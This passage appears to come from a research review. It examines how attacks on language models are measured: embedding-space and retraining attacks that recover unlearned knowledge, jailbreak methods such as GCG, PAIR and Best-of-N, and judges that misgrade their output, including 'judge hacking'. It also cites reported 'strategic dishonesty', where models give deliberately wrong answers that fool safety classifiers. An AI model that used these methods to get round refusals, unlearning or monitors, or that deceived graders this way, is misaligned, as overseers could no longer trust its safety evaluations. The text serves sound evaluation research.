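In the best-known test, Schwinn and colleagues put 55 questions to the version of Llama 2 that had unlearned Harry Potter. The ordinary Llama 2 answered 19 of them correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6%). Under the best attack, the unlearned model answered 17 correctly (30.9%), which the researchers describe as close to the original.

That figure counts a question as answered if the keyword appeared in the model's actual reply or in the text the researchers read out from any intermediate layer, which the model would not normally show. The published paper gives only these combined scores, but the preprint by Schwinn and colleagues also lists scores for the actual reply alone. The table converts both sets of scores into numbers of questions.

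| Attack | Text searched for the keyword | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | all layers | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Universal | actual reply only | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Individual | all layers | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Individual | actual reply only | 11 | 9 | 8 |

Someone who reads only the model's replies gets at most 14 correct answers (25.5%). Universal attacks did better than individual ones throughout. The researchers attribute both this and the lower scores with more vectors to overfitting.

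The researchers tested the universal attacks in the table on the same questions they had used to fit them. When they instead fitted one vector to a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, it got 12 of 42 right (28.6%), or 10 if only the actual reply counts. A vector fitted to half the questions got 5 of the other 28 right (17.9%). The researchers take this as a sign that less fitting helps, as in their tests on harmful requests, but there are too few questions to be sure.

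Sampling error also affects the main result. With 55 questions, a score of 19 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 23% to 48% on questions of this kind, and a score of 17 with about 20% to 44%. The difference between the attacked model and the original could therefore easily be due to chance. The rise from 2 correct answers to 17 is too large to attribute to chance, so the attack, or the repeated attempts that came with it, did bring out answers that a single direct question missed.

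The replies were often poor even when they counted as correct. When asked for the village near Hogwarts, the attacked model correctly named Hogsmeade but placed it near an enchanted forest of the same name, which doesn't exist in the books. When asked to name the three-headed dog in the first book, it wrote several sentences with emojis in place of the name and mentioned three-headed dogs in the second and third books before giving the right answer, Fluffy. A keyword search gives both replies full credit because each contains the correct name.

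### Counting the best of many attempts

All the attack scores in the table are cumulative success rates. For *n* questions, the definition is

$$\text{CU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

where δ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the correct answer to question *i* appears in at least one of the replies, and 0 otherwise. The two scores of the models without an attack, 34.5% and 3.6%, come from a single attempt at each question.

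If a model is only guessing, each guess is right with probability *p*, and the guesses are independent, its chance of at least one hit in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

On a question with four options, *p* is 0.25, so the chance of at least one correct guess in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 99.7%. On a single attempt, a model that knows half the answers should score 62.5%, and one that knows none should score 25%. After twenty attempts, they should score 99.8% and 99.7%, a difference too small to detect with a test of practical length.

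The usual way to correct a score for guessing is to subtract the chance rate and divide by what remains:

$$\text{corrected} = \frac{\text{observed}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

With one attempt, this turns 62.5% back into 50%. With twenty, the denominator is 0.003, so one unlucky question would swing the result wildly.

The Harry Potter questions have no answer options, so the chance rate is much lower, but nobody knows what it is. It must also vary between questions, because the names of Harry's two best friends are easier to guess than the name of a spider, particularly when the questions mention "Harry" and "Hogwarts". One could estimate the rate by searching the same replies for a wrong name of the same kind, such as Remus Lupin when the question asks for Harry's godfather. If wrong names appeared at least once about as often as right ones, the score would reflect guessing. Schwinn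 and colleagues don't report a check like this.

To test repetition by itself, they asked the unlearned model each question 100 times with no attack, sampling from the ten most likely next tokens at a setting that favours unusual choices. The model gave the right answer at least once for 27.8% of the questions, though that isn't a whole number out of 55 (the nearest is 15 questions, or 27.3%). Two earlier methods of reading unlearned facts out of a model's layers reached only 7.2% and 9.0%.

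Random sampling found answers to about 15 questions, while the best embedding-space attack found 14 in the model's actual replies, or 17 with the intermediate layers included. Most of what the attack recovered may therefore have been obtainable by asking a hundred times, though the paper doesn't show whether the two methods answered the same questions. The vectors may also have made right answers more frequent, which would matter to an attacker, but a cumulative score doesn't measure frequency.

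When the researchers combined sampling with the attack, the unlearned model's score rose to 38.2%, or 21 questions, compared with 34.5%, or 19 questions, for the original model. The unlearned model is very unlikely to contain more knowledge about Harry Potter than the model it was made from. The original had only one attempt at each question and would probably have scored well above 34.5% with a hundred. For the same reason, the attack's earlier score of 30.9%, against the original's 34.5%, doesn't mean that it restored nine-tenths of the lost knowledge.

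The sampling result still gives some support to the view that the knowledge survived. If the model had the same 3.6% chance of answering every question correctly, a hundred attempts would have produced at least one correct answer on about 97% of them. The actual figure was 27.8%, so the right answer hardly ever came up on most questions and must have been much more likely on some others. We would expect this variation from a model that has kept some facts and lost others, although easy-to-guess questions would produce it too.

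### Word overlap on invented authors

The second test uses TOFU, the questions about invented authors. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the answers, made it unlearn some of them by two methods, and scored its replies by ROUGE-1, which counts the words a reply shares with the reference answer. The two unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack, and between 0.49 and 0.54 with one. The number of vectors made little difference, and neither did fitting one universal attack instead of many individual ones. On questions not used in the fitting, the best score was 0.52. (The text of an appendix gives 0.41, but its table and the body of the paper have 0.52.)

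A higher ROUGE score does not always mean a more accurate answer. Suppose the reference is "The author was born in Lisbon in 1961." The reply "The author was born in Madrid in 1974" shares six of the eight words and scores 0.75, even though the place and the year are both wrong. The reply "Lisbon" names the correct city but contains only one of the eight reference words, so it scores 0.125, or 0.22 on the version of the score that also penalizes extra words.

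The paper gives no score for the model before unlearning, so it is also unclear how much there was to recover. It defines the cumulative score as the lowest score among the replies to a question. This may be a mistake, since the highest score would fit the paper's worst-case argument, but it leaves some doubt about what the reported numbers are.

The same reservations apply to the experiment on the text of the first Harry Potter book. Word overlap doubled, but for two sentences of 18 words each, that is a rise from two shared words to four, and common words such as "the" and "said" count as much as any other.

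### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

Che and colleagues made the largest comparison, using WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. They applied eight unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 and kept eight snapshots of each run. With one model published by another group, this gave them 65 models.

They then tried eleven attacks on every model. Five change only the text of the prompt: two gradient-guided token searches (GCG and AutoPrompt), a search that uses perplexity, a version of PAIR, and a handwritten prompt. The other six, which they call model tampering, alter the model or its internal vectors. One perturbs the input embeddings, another perturbs the hidden states at an early layer, and a third deletes 15% of the weights. The remaining three retrain the model on either Wikipedia text or biology papers.

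Che and colleagues' embedding attack differs from the one in *Soft Prompt Threats*. They perturbed a standard line that introduces the test, not the questions, and limited how far the vectors could move. They fitted the vectors to 64 questions kept out of the test, apparently targeting the right answers instead of an opening that agrees to the request.

The table gives accuracy for the best snapshot of each method, where guessing would give 25%. The last column is a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests longer written answers and so shows whether unlearning has damaged the model's fluency.

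| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
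| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

The large numbers in the fourth column come from retraining, the only approach that recovered more than 30 percentage points from every method that had left the model usable. Embedding and hidden-state perturbations needed much less compute than GCG (600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, against at least 5,120 forward passes), but they did not recover knowledge on the scale that retraining did. On this evidence, an embedding attack can leave a good deal of a model's knowledge unrecovered.

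A single retraining update on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. This is particularly good evidence that the knowledge was still there, because one update on such texts can't have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that retraining on biology also restored unlearned knowledge of computer security.

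Hidden-state attacks can match this without retraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues removed certain directions from an unlearned model's hidden states. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. A continuous attack can evidently leave recall intact, at least on four-option multiple-choice questions.

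A rise in accuracy may also come from repairing a broken model. Two of the models in the table, Gradient Difference and TAR, could barely write fluently. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), retraining raised a similarly broken model's accuracy on the unlearned questions by 16.5 points. That model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, one of the two methods in the TOFU tests. Its accuracy on general questions also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%, because the retraining had partly repaired the whole model. An evaluator who tested only the unlearned subject would have mistaken the gain for recovered knowledge.

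### Tampering as a forecast of future prompts

Che and colleagues also propose using tampering to estimate what unforeseen prompts could extract from a model, whether or not its weights are open. They consider this estimate conservative, meaning it is more likely to overstate what such prompts could extract than to understate it. The better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Retraining also matched or beat a private attack on 60 of the 65. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran that attack, which most of the research team had never seen.

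This claim rests on retraining and doesn't hold for embedding attacks. The success of embedding attacks did rise and fall with that of the text attacks, so they help predict which models are vulnerable. The correlations with the Institute's private attack were weaker, and the researchers describe only weight deletion and retraining on Wikipedia text as still clearly predictive. The 65 models are also snapshots of a few training runs on one Llama model, so they are far from independent.

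Prediction was even weaker for a different test. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio correlated with results on the Institute's own biology evaluation (*r* = 0.64). But after the researchers allowed for this correlation, the amount an attack recovered on WMDP-Bio predicted little about performance on the other evaluation, so an elicited WMDP score partly reflects the benchmark itself.

### Models that never learned the material

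When an attack raises an unlearned model's score, the model may have recovered knowledge or become better at taking the test. The table suggests that test-taking may explain some of the gain, since the best text attack raised the original Llama 3's score by 5 points even though that model had unlearned nothing.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide a much better control. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents on dangerous biology from the training data. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. They also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data. If the filter works, the filtered model has no hidden knowledge for an attack to elicit.

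A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology by choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore made two stricter tests. The first drops every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, which never shows the model the options together, so it can't benefit from comparing them. The researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjust for length, and check whether the correct answer has the highest probability.

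O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with perturbations at five depths in the network. They fitted the perturbations to make the model answer 32 separate questions correctly. On the multiple-choice test, the attacks were "surprisingly effective" even against filtered models. On the cloze test, the same kind of attack failed. They suspect that the perturbations led the models to use general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

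They offer this as speculation, and the filtered models may have retained scraps of knowledge that help them recognise an answer but not produce it. However, another of their experiments supports the speculation. They trained filtered models on biology documents that a language model had rewritten to be false, hoping to make them even more ignorant, but scores often went up. False documents can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that here too the models had become better at exploiting the format of the test.

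In the experiments of Che and colleagues, the best text attack never raised an unlearned model's score above 39%, which is less than the longest-answer rule gets with no knowledge. Those gains could be recall, but we can't tell from the scores. The 57% to 71% that most models reached after retraining is harder to explain without recall.

Retraining most clearly distinguishes hidden knowledge from absent knowledge. A handful of training steps on at most a few hundred texts reversed unlearning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They still did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so the filter had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. Combining the filter with a method that scrambles hidden states on dangerous topics also made the models harder to attack through their hidden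 states.

Recent work still relies on small tests. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) runs four recovery attacks on unlearned models, but uses only 5 questions to score GCG and 25 to score a method that puts worked examples in the prompt. With 5 questions, one answer changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

### From short facts to long answers

Nearly all of these tests ask for a name or a choice between four options. The results are hard to apply to an attacker who wants instructions from a refusing model, because the two situations differ in several ways.

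In the Harry Potter tests, the forced opening set up much of the answer. One reply begins "Indeed, the village is named", so the model only has to get the next word or two right. The opening of a reply to a harmful request only introduces a guide, and the model then has to write hundreds of tokens with the vectors still in its input. The Hogsmeade reply named the village correctly but made an error in the same sentence.

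A long answer also has more places to go wrong. Suppose a bread recipe contains 20 quantities, temperatures and times, and each has a 95% chance of staying correct under an attack. If the errors are independent, all 20 are correct in only 36% of replies. If the chance is 90%, that share falls to 12%. An attack could therefore do very well on questions like Schwinn and colleagues' and still produce errors in most recipes.

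Cumulative scoring makes this even harder to see, because it counts an attack as a success if just one reply in twenty is good. An attacker can look up twenty candidate names, but checking twenty sets of instructions may take the expertise the attacker wanted from the model.

Unlearning is meant to damage a model's knowledge, while refusal training seems to leave it intact, as Nikolić and colleagues found for mathematics and biology. A refusing model may therefore give better answers under attack than an unlearned one.

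Most studies that attacked refusing models with continuous perturbations didn't measure correctness in those experiments. Che and colleagues ran their eleven attacks on nine more versions of Llama 3, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. They scored the replies with the StrongREJECT grader, which doesn't measure factual accuracy, so their results can't be used to calculate a jailbreak tax.

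The filtered models would make a good test case. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which a model acquires from a small number of documents, from propensities such as attempting to comply with a harmful request, which need no precise facts. They expect filtering to remove knowledge but not propensities. If they are right, someone could train a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart to refuse, attack both, and have the same grader mark the replies. The filtered model never learned the subject, so the attack's success rate on it would measure how often a reply can count as a success without that knowledge.

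## Whether graders can tell a harmful answer from an empty one

Researchers can grade replies to arithmetic or Harry Potter questions against an answer key. Harmful requests seldom have one, and a single study can produce thousands of replies, so researchers usually use a program to grade them. The success rate they report then depends on the program as well as the attack.

### What each kind of grader can detect

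The simplest grader checks a reply for a list of refusal phrases and counts it as a success if none appears. This works badly for embedding-space attacks because the attacker has already optimised the reply to open agreeably, so the grader does little more than confirm that the optimisation worked. It would count an empty reply such as "Sure, the answer is the answer is the answer is" as a success.

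Some studies use toxicity classifiers instead. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that these estimate whether a text contains harmful content, not whether it fulfils a request.

A trained harm classifier receives both the request and the reply. HarmBench's classifier is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained to detect whether a reply carries out the harmful behaviour described. Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to judge replies, using either a yes-or-no question or detailed instructions such as StrongREJECT's.

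| Grader | Compliance | Coherence | Correctness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | only whether a stock refusal is missing | no | no | no |
| Toxicity classifier | no | no | no | no |
| Trained harm classifier | usually | partly | no | no |
| Prompted language model | depends heavily on the model and instructions | usually | only errors the model can recognise | partly, for instance through a rating for detail |

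Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, propose a way to check compliance without asking about it directly. A language model is given only the reply and infers what request the reply would answer. The model then writes five similar requests for different things and compares each with the reconstructed request to judge which, if either, matches the original. The reply counts as a success if the model picks the reconstruction in most of the comparisons.

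This should catch replies that go off topic or only repeat the request. But it doesn't detect false answers, because "Sure, the answer is 64", followed by its working, would lead back to the baker's question just as well as the correct 54.

### The same attacks under different graders

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight text attacks on three open-weight models and graded the results in three ways. The results differed most for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with a list of refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions.

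The researchers read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. If someone asked that model in Zulu for a bread recipe, it might reply "A recipe for bread", which neither refuses the request nor gives a recipe.

No grader was always the strictest. For an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, the trained classifier gave a success rate of 0%, while the StrongREJECT-style judge gave 37.3%.

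Changing the model behind a prompted judge can matter just as much. Davis and colleagues asked three small models (8 to 12 billion parameters) the same yes-or-no question about replies obtained with an improved version of GCG. The reported success rates were 6%, 10% and 88%, but each judge had its own run of the attack, so the judges did not grade identical replies.

The same researchers tested graders on replies that people had already sorted by type. Refusal-phrase matching counted every incoherent reply as a success. The three yes-or-no judges counted none of them, but two also rejected most genuine answers. The third accepted about 70% of the full answers but also 38% of generic refusals.

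### Agreement with people

Human labels are needed to show which grader is wrong, and on ordinary collections of replies the better ones do fairly well. Mu compared six graders on 400 replies from five attacks, refusals included. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of them and StrongREJECT's instructions on 89.5%. The best result, 92.3%, came from JADES, a method that splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. (The team that proposed JADES also created this set of replies, which may favour it.)

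The agreement is less reassuring when most replies are failures. In a second set of 330 replies, none of them an explicit refusal, people had labelled only 73 as successes, so a grader that labelled every reply a failure would have been right 78% of the time. One prompted judge was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged as harmful really were (its precision).

The same grader's results also vary between datasets. *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that the HarmBench classifier agreed with people on only 78.3% of its examples and wrongly flagged many harmless ones. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested the classifier on 596 replies from HarmBench's own validation set, where it caught 97.4% of the harmful replies with a precision of 83.5%. Three prompted language models missed between about a third and nearly all of those harmful replies. *Know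 Thy Judge* (2025) found that small changes that leave a reply just as harmful can raise the share of harmful replies a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points.

### The Coin Flip study

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on attack output much more thoroughly. Its corresponding author, Leo Schwinn, also led the work on *Soft Prompt Threats*. The researchers argue that developers validate judges on one kind of text and then use them on another. An attack can distort a model's replies, each model has its own style, and some topics are harder to judge than others. Explicit violence, for example, is easier to recognise than subtle propaganda.

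The researchers took 100 of HarmBench's 400 test requests and put them to four open-weight models: Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Qwen3 with 32 billion. They used five methods, which differ in how much they depend on a judge:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged and samples several replies.
- GCG optimises a string of tokens towards an agreeable opening.
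- GCG-REINFORCE changes GCG's objective to include a judge's verdicts on the replies.
- Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts with random changes to the characters in the request, and keeps the reply a judge considers most harmful.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request.

An attack that optimises for a judge's "harmful" rating, or makes thousands of attempts to get one, may find replies that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. The researchers call this "judge hacking" and expected it from GCG-REINFORCE and Best-of-N. They count PAIR among the attacks that don't use a judge's feedback, although they also describe it as using that feedback.

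The researchers first graded all the output with a trained version of StrongREJECT. People then labelled only the replies it had flagged as harmful, using a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid annotators, who first had to pass a quiz, to label 4,272 more. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid annotators' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

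(These two numbers add up to 6,642, which is also the figure in the abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* listed by the ICML conference. One passage in the March 2026 version gives 6,442, apparently a misprint. The same version describes 1,437 replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%. These must be the wrong way round, since the text also says that the number of replies falls as the harm score rises.)

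If the counts are right, only 22% of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful according to the annotators. This figure doesn't estimate StrongREJECT's general precision, because methods that sample heavily can contribute many flagged replies for the same request.

### Accuracy close to chance

The researchers then tested four other judges: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 of the labelled replies, half harmful and half harmless for every pairing of attack and model, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

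Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. For directly prompted replies, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of those from Llama 3.1 and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. These differences are much less certain than the low overall average. Each of the 20 pairings of attack and model had an average of 137 replies, and a judge guessing at random would often score anywhere from 42% to 58% on a sample of that size.

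Moving the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful would not have helped much. For Llama 3.1, JailJudge gave a random harmful reply a higher score than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with the 50% expected from random scoring.

Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On replies that the other three judges all got wrong, one judge was right only 17% of the time. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

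The researchers recommend using requests that are easier to judge. The judges' average accuracy rose to 70% on the easiest 41 of the 100 requests. But the researchers chose those 41 by the judges' accuracy on the same labels, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

Human raters also did not find replies more harmful as optimisation continued. The researchers think this supports the idea that optimisation gets past a refusal without improving the content that follows. They acknowledge that StrongREJECT had already removed most refusals from the sample, which would help explain why the harmful share started high and stayed flat.

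### How low accuracy fits with high agreement

The Coin Flip study and Mu's tested judges on different replies, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. If 800 of an attack's 1,000 replies are plain refusals that any judge would recognise, a judge that gets all of those right and only 55% of the other 200 is still 91% accurate overall. Coin Flip labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which removed most of the easy cases. StrongREJECT had already wrongly flagged the harmless replies that remained, so it is not very surprising that other judges got them wrong too.

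That doesn't explain everything, since several graders also did well on Mu's second set, which had no explicit refusals. Mu ran the prompted methods on a newer and larger language model than any of the four judges in the Coin Flip study, and no one selected Mu's replies for having fooled a judge. A well-instructed recent model may therefore do much better than chance, though no one has tested this on the Coin Flip replies.

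The hard cases still matter most for a success rate, because every reported success is a reply that a judge has flagged. The researchers therefore correct the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision:

$$\text{corrected ASR} = \text{reported ASR} \times \text{precision}$$

If a judge marks 80% of requests as successful but only 30% of the replies it flags are harmful, the corrected success rate is 24%. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate.

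The correction assumes that each success is based on one flagged reply. If each flagged reply has an independent 30% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 83%. The researchers therefore advise collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. The correction also can't account for real successes that StrongREJECT missed, because multiplying by the precision can never raise a success rate. The study can't show how many there were, since nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT rejected.

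None of the study's five attacks optimises input vectors directly, so it has no results for embedding-space attacks. The researchers suggest testing these in future work. The replies they produce could be easier or harder to judge than those in the study, depending on whether the optimised vectors distort the text.

### Errors in fact

Even the corrected rates measure only whether the model tried to comply, because that is what the annotators rated. Their guidelines allowed them to call a reply harmful even if its code would not run or its instructions would fail. The wrong answer to the baker's question gets a 5 on that scale, and a judge that agreed perfectly with these annotators would still miss every factual error.

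Language models are not very good at finding such errors, even when that is their task. *JudgeBench*, by Tan and colleagues, tested judges on pairs of responses to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where one response was objectively better. Many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Newer models may do better, but judging harmful replies is usually harder because the judge sees only one reply and has nothing to compare it to.

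A model may also give a wrong answer on purpose. According to the Coin Flip paper, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful and fools safety classifiers but is deliberately wrong. They call this "strategic dishonesty". In the earlier example, the arithmetic-refusing model would be doing this if it knew that 54 rolls were left and wrote 64.

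Dishonesty would be a third explanation for a bad forced answer, besides missing knowledge and damage from the attack. In that case the model has the knowledge and can still process the request, so a more knowledgeable model or a gentler attack would not necessarily fix the answer. It is unknown whether embedding-space attacks produce dishonest answers. Their loss rewards only an agreeable opening, which a dishonest answer can have as easily as an honest one.

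### False successes on circuit-breaker models

Judges seem to make more mistakes on some models than on others. Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to produce meaningless text when it starts to deal with unsafe content. A reply from such a model can therefore begin like an answer and then turn into nonsense.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the Best-of-N attack and checked by hand every reply their judge flagged. The judge was GPT-4o with HarmBench's grading instructions, not the trained HarmBench classifier. They already knew some of its typical mistakes, such as accepting replies that only restated the request or tried to decipher the request's scrambled spelling. To reduce these errors, they rejected replies that were 50 words or fewer or barely differed from the request.

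False positives still made up 43% on a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3. On Cygnet, a commercial model with circuit breakers and other defences, the figures were 38% and 20%. On the other text models they were between 1% and 6%. Hughes and colleagues accepted incomplete answers that gave some relevant information, so a stricter standard would have produced more false positives.

The success rate on the circuit-breaker model was 52% after the hand check. If 43% is the share of flagged requests that failed the check, the rate based on the judge alone was about 91%, close to the 94% for an undefended Llama model.

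The odd text may not be the only reason for these errors. Best-of-N stops at the first reply the judge flags, whether that reply is a genuine success or a false one. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one attempt in 2,000. If one attempt in 100 on a weakly defended model is a genuine success, only about 5% of the replies that end the search are false. If a better defended model gives a genuine success only once in 2,000 attempts, half of them are false, even though the judge's error rate is the same. Stronger defences therefore increase the share of apparent successes that are false, and longer searches give the judge more chances to make an error.

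An audit in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) fits this account. The paper made 10,000 attempts per request on a small Qwen model and labelled 500 of the replies by hand. It estimated that 79% of the replies that the HarmBench classifier flagged were harmful, but only 14% of those that another judge, Granite, flagged. For the 20 hardest requests to break, it checked 97 replies that only Granite had flagged, and 2 were harmful. However, the HarmBench classifier caught only 30% of the harmful replies that at least one judge had flagged, while Granite caught 85%.

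### The circuit-breaker dispute

The most direct evidence about graders and embedding-space attacks comes from a disagreement over a defence called circuit breakers. Its developers reported that it held up well even against embedding-space attacks that put no limits on the vectors. This was surprising because such attacks nearly always succeed in other fields. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the test using the developers' code and evaluation script, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

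They changed the attack by replacing the optimiser with signed gradient descent, starting the vectors from a meaningful sentence instead of a repeated character, and generating 20 replies at intervals as it ran. They counted a request as broken if the classifier flagged any of the 20.

| Test | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
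| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

Changing the starting point stopped the models from repeating the starting character after the agreeable opening. Fixing this repetition and the optimiser raised the success rates by about 42 percentage points without giving the judge more chances to make a mistake, so the original evaluation clearly underestimated the attack.

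The increase from just over half to 100% is harder to interpret, because it also gave the judge more chances to make mistakes. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 randomly chosen replies, apparently ones the judge had flagged as harmful, and found one false positive. Other replies to the same request showed that the attack had still succeeded. They also read 20 replies that the judge had rejected and found that 3 were harmful. They concluded that the judge had probably not overestimated the success rate.

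### Twenty chances for a false success

If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 20 harmless replies is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. With 20 attempts per request, a defence that never produced a harmful reply would appear to fail on nearly two thirds of requests. The 5% rate is one error in 20 replies, but Schwinn and Geisler's wording leaves open whether they read 20 replies in all or 20 from each of the two models. If they read 40, one error would be a rate of 2.5%, and the chance would be 40%.

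The one error in 20 is the share of flagged replies that were harmless, but this calculation needs *f*, the share of harmless replies that the judge flags. The two can differ a lot. If the classifier flagged half of all replies and the hand checks were representative, 2.5 of every 100 replies would be harmless but flagged, and 42.5 would be harmless and not flagged. *f* would then be about 5.6%, so 5% is a reasonable figure here, but *f* would rise or fall with the share of replies the classifier flagged.

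The assumption that the judge's errors are independent is also doubtful. All 20 replies came from successive stages of one attack on one request, so they were probably similar. A judge that correctly rejected one would tend to reject the rest, and the real chance of a false success would then be below 64%.

Even at 64%, false positives alone could not have produced the result. If the additional replies had brought no genuine successes, the rate for Mistral would have risen from 57.2% to about 85%, not 100%. If ten requests had truly resisted the attack, the chance that the judge would wrongly flag at least one reply to each would be 0.64<sup>10</sup>, or about 1%. So Schwinn and Geisler's conclusion holds up fairly well if the judge makes errors at roughly this rate on every request.

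The hand check is too small to establish that rate. One error in 20 is compatible with a true share of about 0.1% to 25%. The errors may also be concentrated in requests where the attack fails, which would inflate the success rate. For example, if an attack is tested on 100 requests, it might produce 15 harmful replies to each of 80 requests, all correctly flagged, and none to the other 20. If the judge wrongly flags 3 replies to each of those 20, then 60 of the 1,260 flagged replies are false positives, or just under 5%. A random sample of 20 flagged replies would contain about one false positive on average, which is the number Schwinn and Geisler found. The reported success rate would be 100%, while the true rate would be 80%.

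The three harmful replies that the judge missed do little to offset this. They are a good reason to think that the single-reply rates of 57.2% and 51.7% are not too high. But when one flagged reply in 20 is enough to count a request as a success, a single false positive can make that count wrong, while the judge can miss several harmful replies as long as it flags another.

The attack probably made both models comply with the great majority of the requests, but it is much less certain that they complied with all of them. The hand check found no sign that the answers were mostly empty. It provides little evidence about whether they were correct, because Schwinn and Geisler report checking the classifier's verdicts, not the facts in the replies.

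Some of the rise to 100% may also have come from sending each request repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each with no attack. All 50 counted as broken when they checked the replies against a list of refusal phrases, and half did when they used a StrongREJECT-style judge. The replies included incoherent and unrelated text. Schwinn and Geisler could have measured this effect by generating 20 replies per request without the optimised vectors and grading them with the same classifier.

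To check the 100% figure, someone would have to read the flagged replies to each request until they found a really harmful one. Hughes and colleagues came close to doing this for a text attack. They reviewed every flagged reply and ruled out a large part of the apparent successes on a circuit-breaker model.

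## What a correct answer says about real danger

Someone who reads every flagged reply, discards the empty ones and confirms that the rest are true will know what the model can write under attack. Whether the attack has made anyone more dangerous also depends on who reads the reply and what they could have found elsewhere.

### From a reply to an action

An attack adds to real danger only if six things are true. An attack success rate bears on two of them at most.

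| Condition | Evidence it needs | What an ASR contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The model complied. | Human readers, or a judge with a known error rate | Direct support, subject to the judge's errors |
| The text is coherent. | A reading of whole replies | Some support, unless the grader only looks for refusal phrases |
| The text is correct. | An answer key, an expert, or a test that tries out the result | None |
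| The knowledge was the model's own. | A target without the answer, and the same attack on a model that never learned the subject | None |
| It is more than the person could find otherwise. | A comparison group with a search engine and no model | None |
| The person can act on it. | People attempting the task | None |

Take a model trained to refuse questions about baking, and an attack that makes it answer all 100 requests in a test. Perhaps 90 of the answers are readable, 60 of those are correct, and 55 of those draw on the model's own knowledge. If only 10 of the 55 contain anything a cookbook doesn't, and a beginner could follow 4 of the 10, the attack has given a beginner 4 useful answers. The success rate would be 100% whether that last number was 0 or 90. (A low number isn't automatically reassuring, since a single answer could be enough if the subject were a weapon.)

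Whether the answer came from the model's own knowledge matters here for a different reason than in tests of unlearning. An attacker learns nothing if the optimised vectors carried the answer, because the attacker must have had it already. If the model guessed correctly, the attacker has a true answer but no more reason to trust it than a false one.

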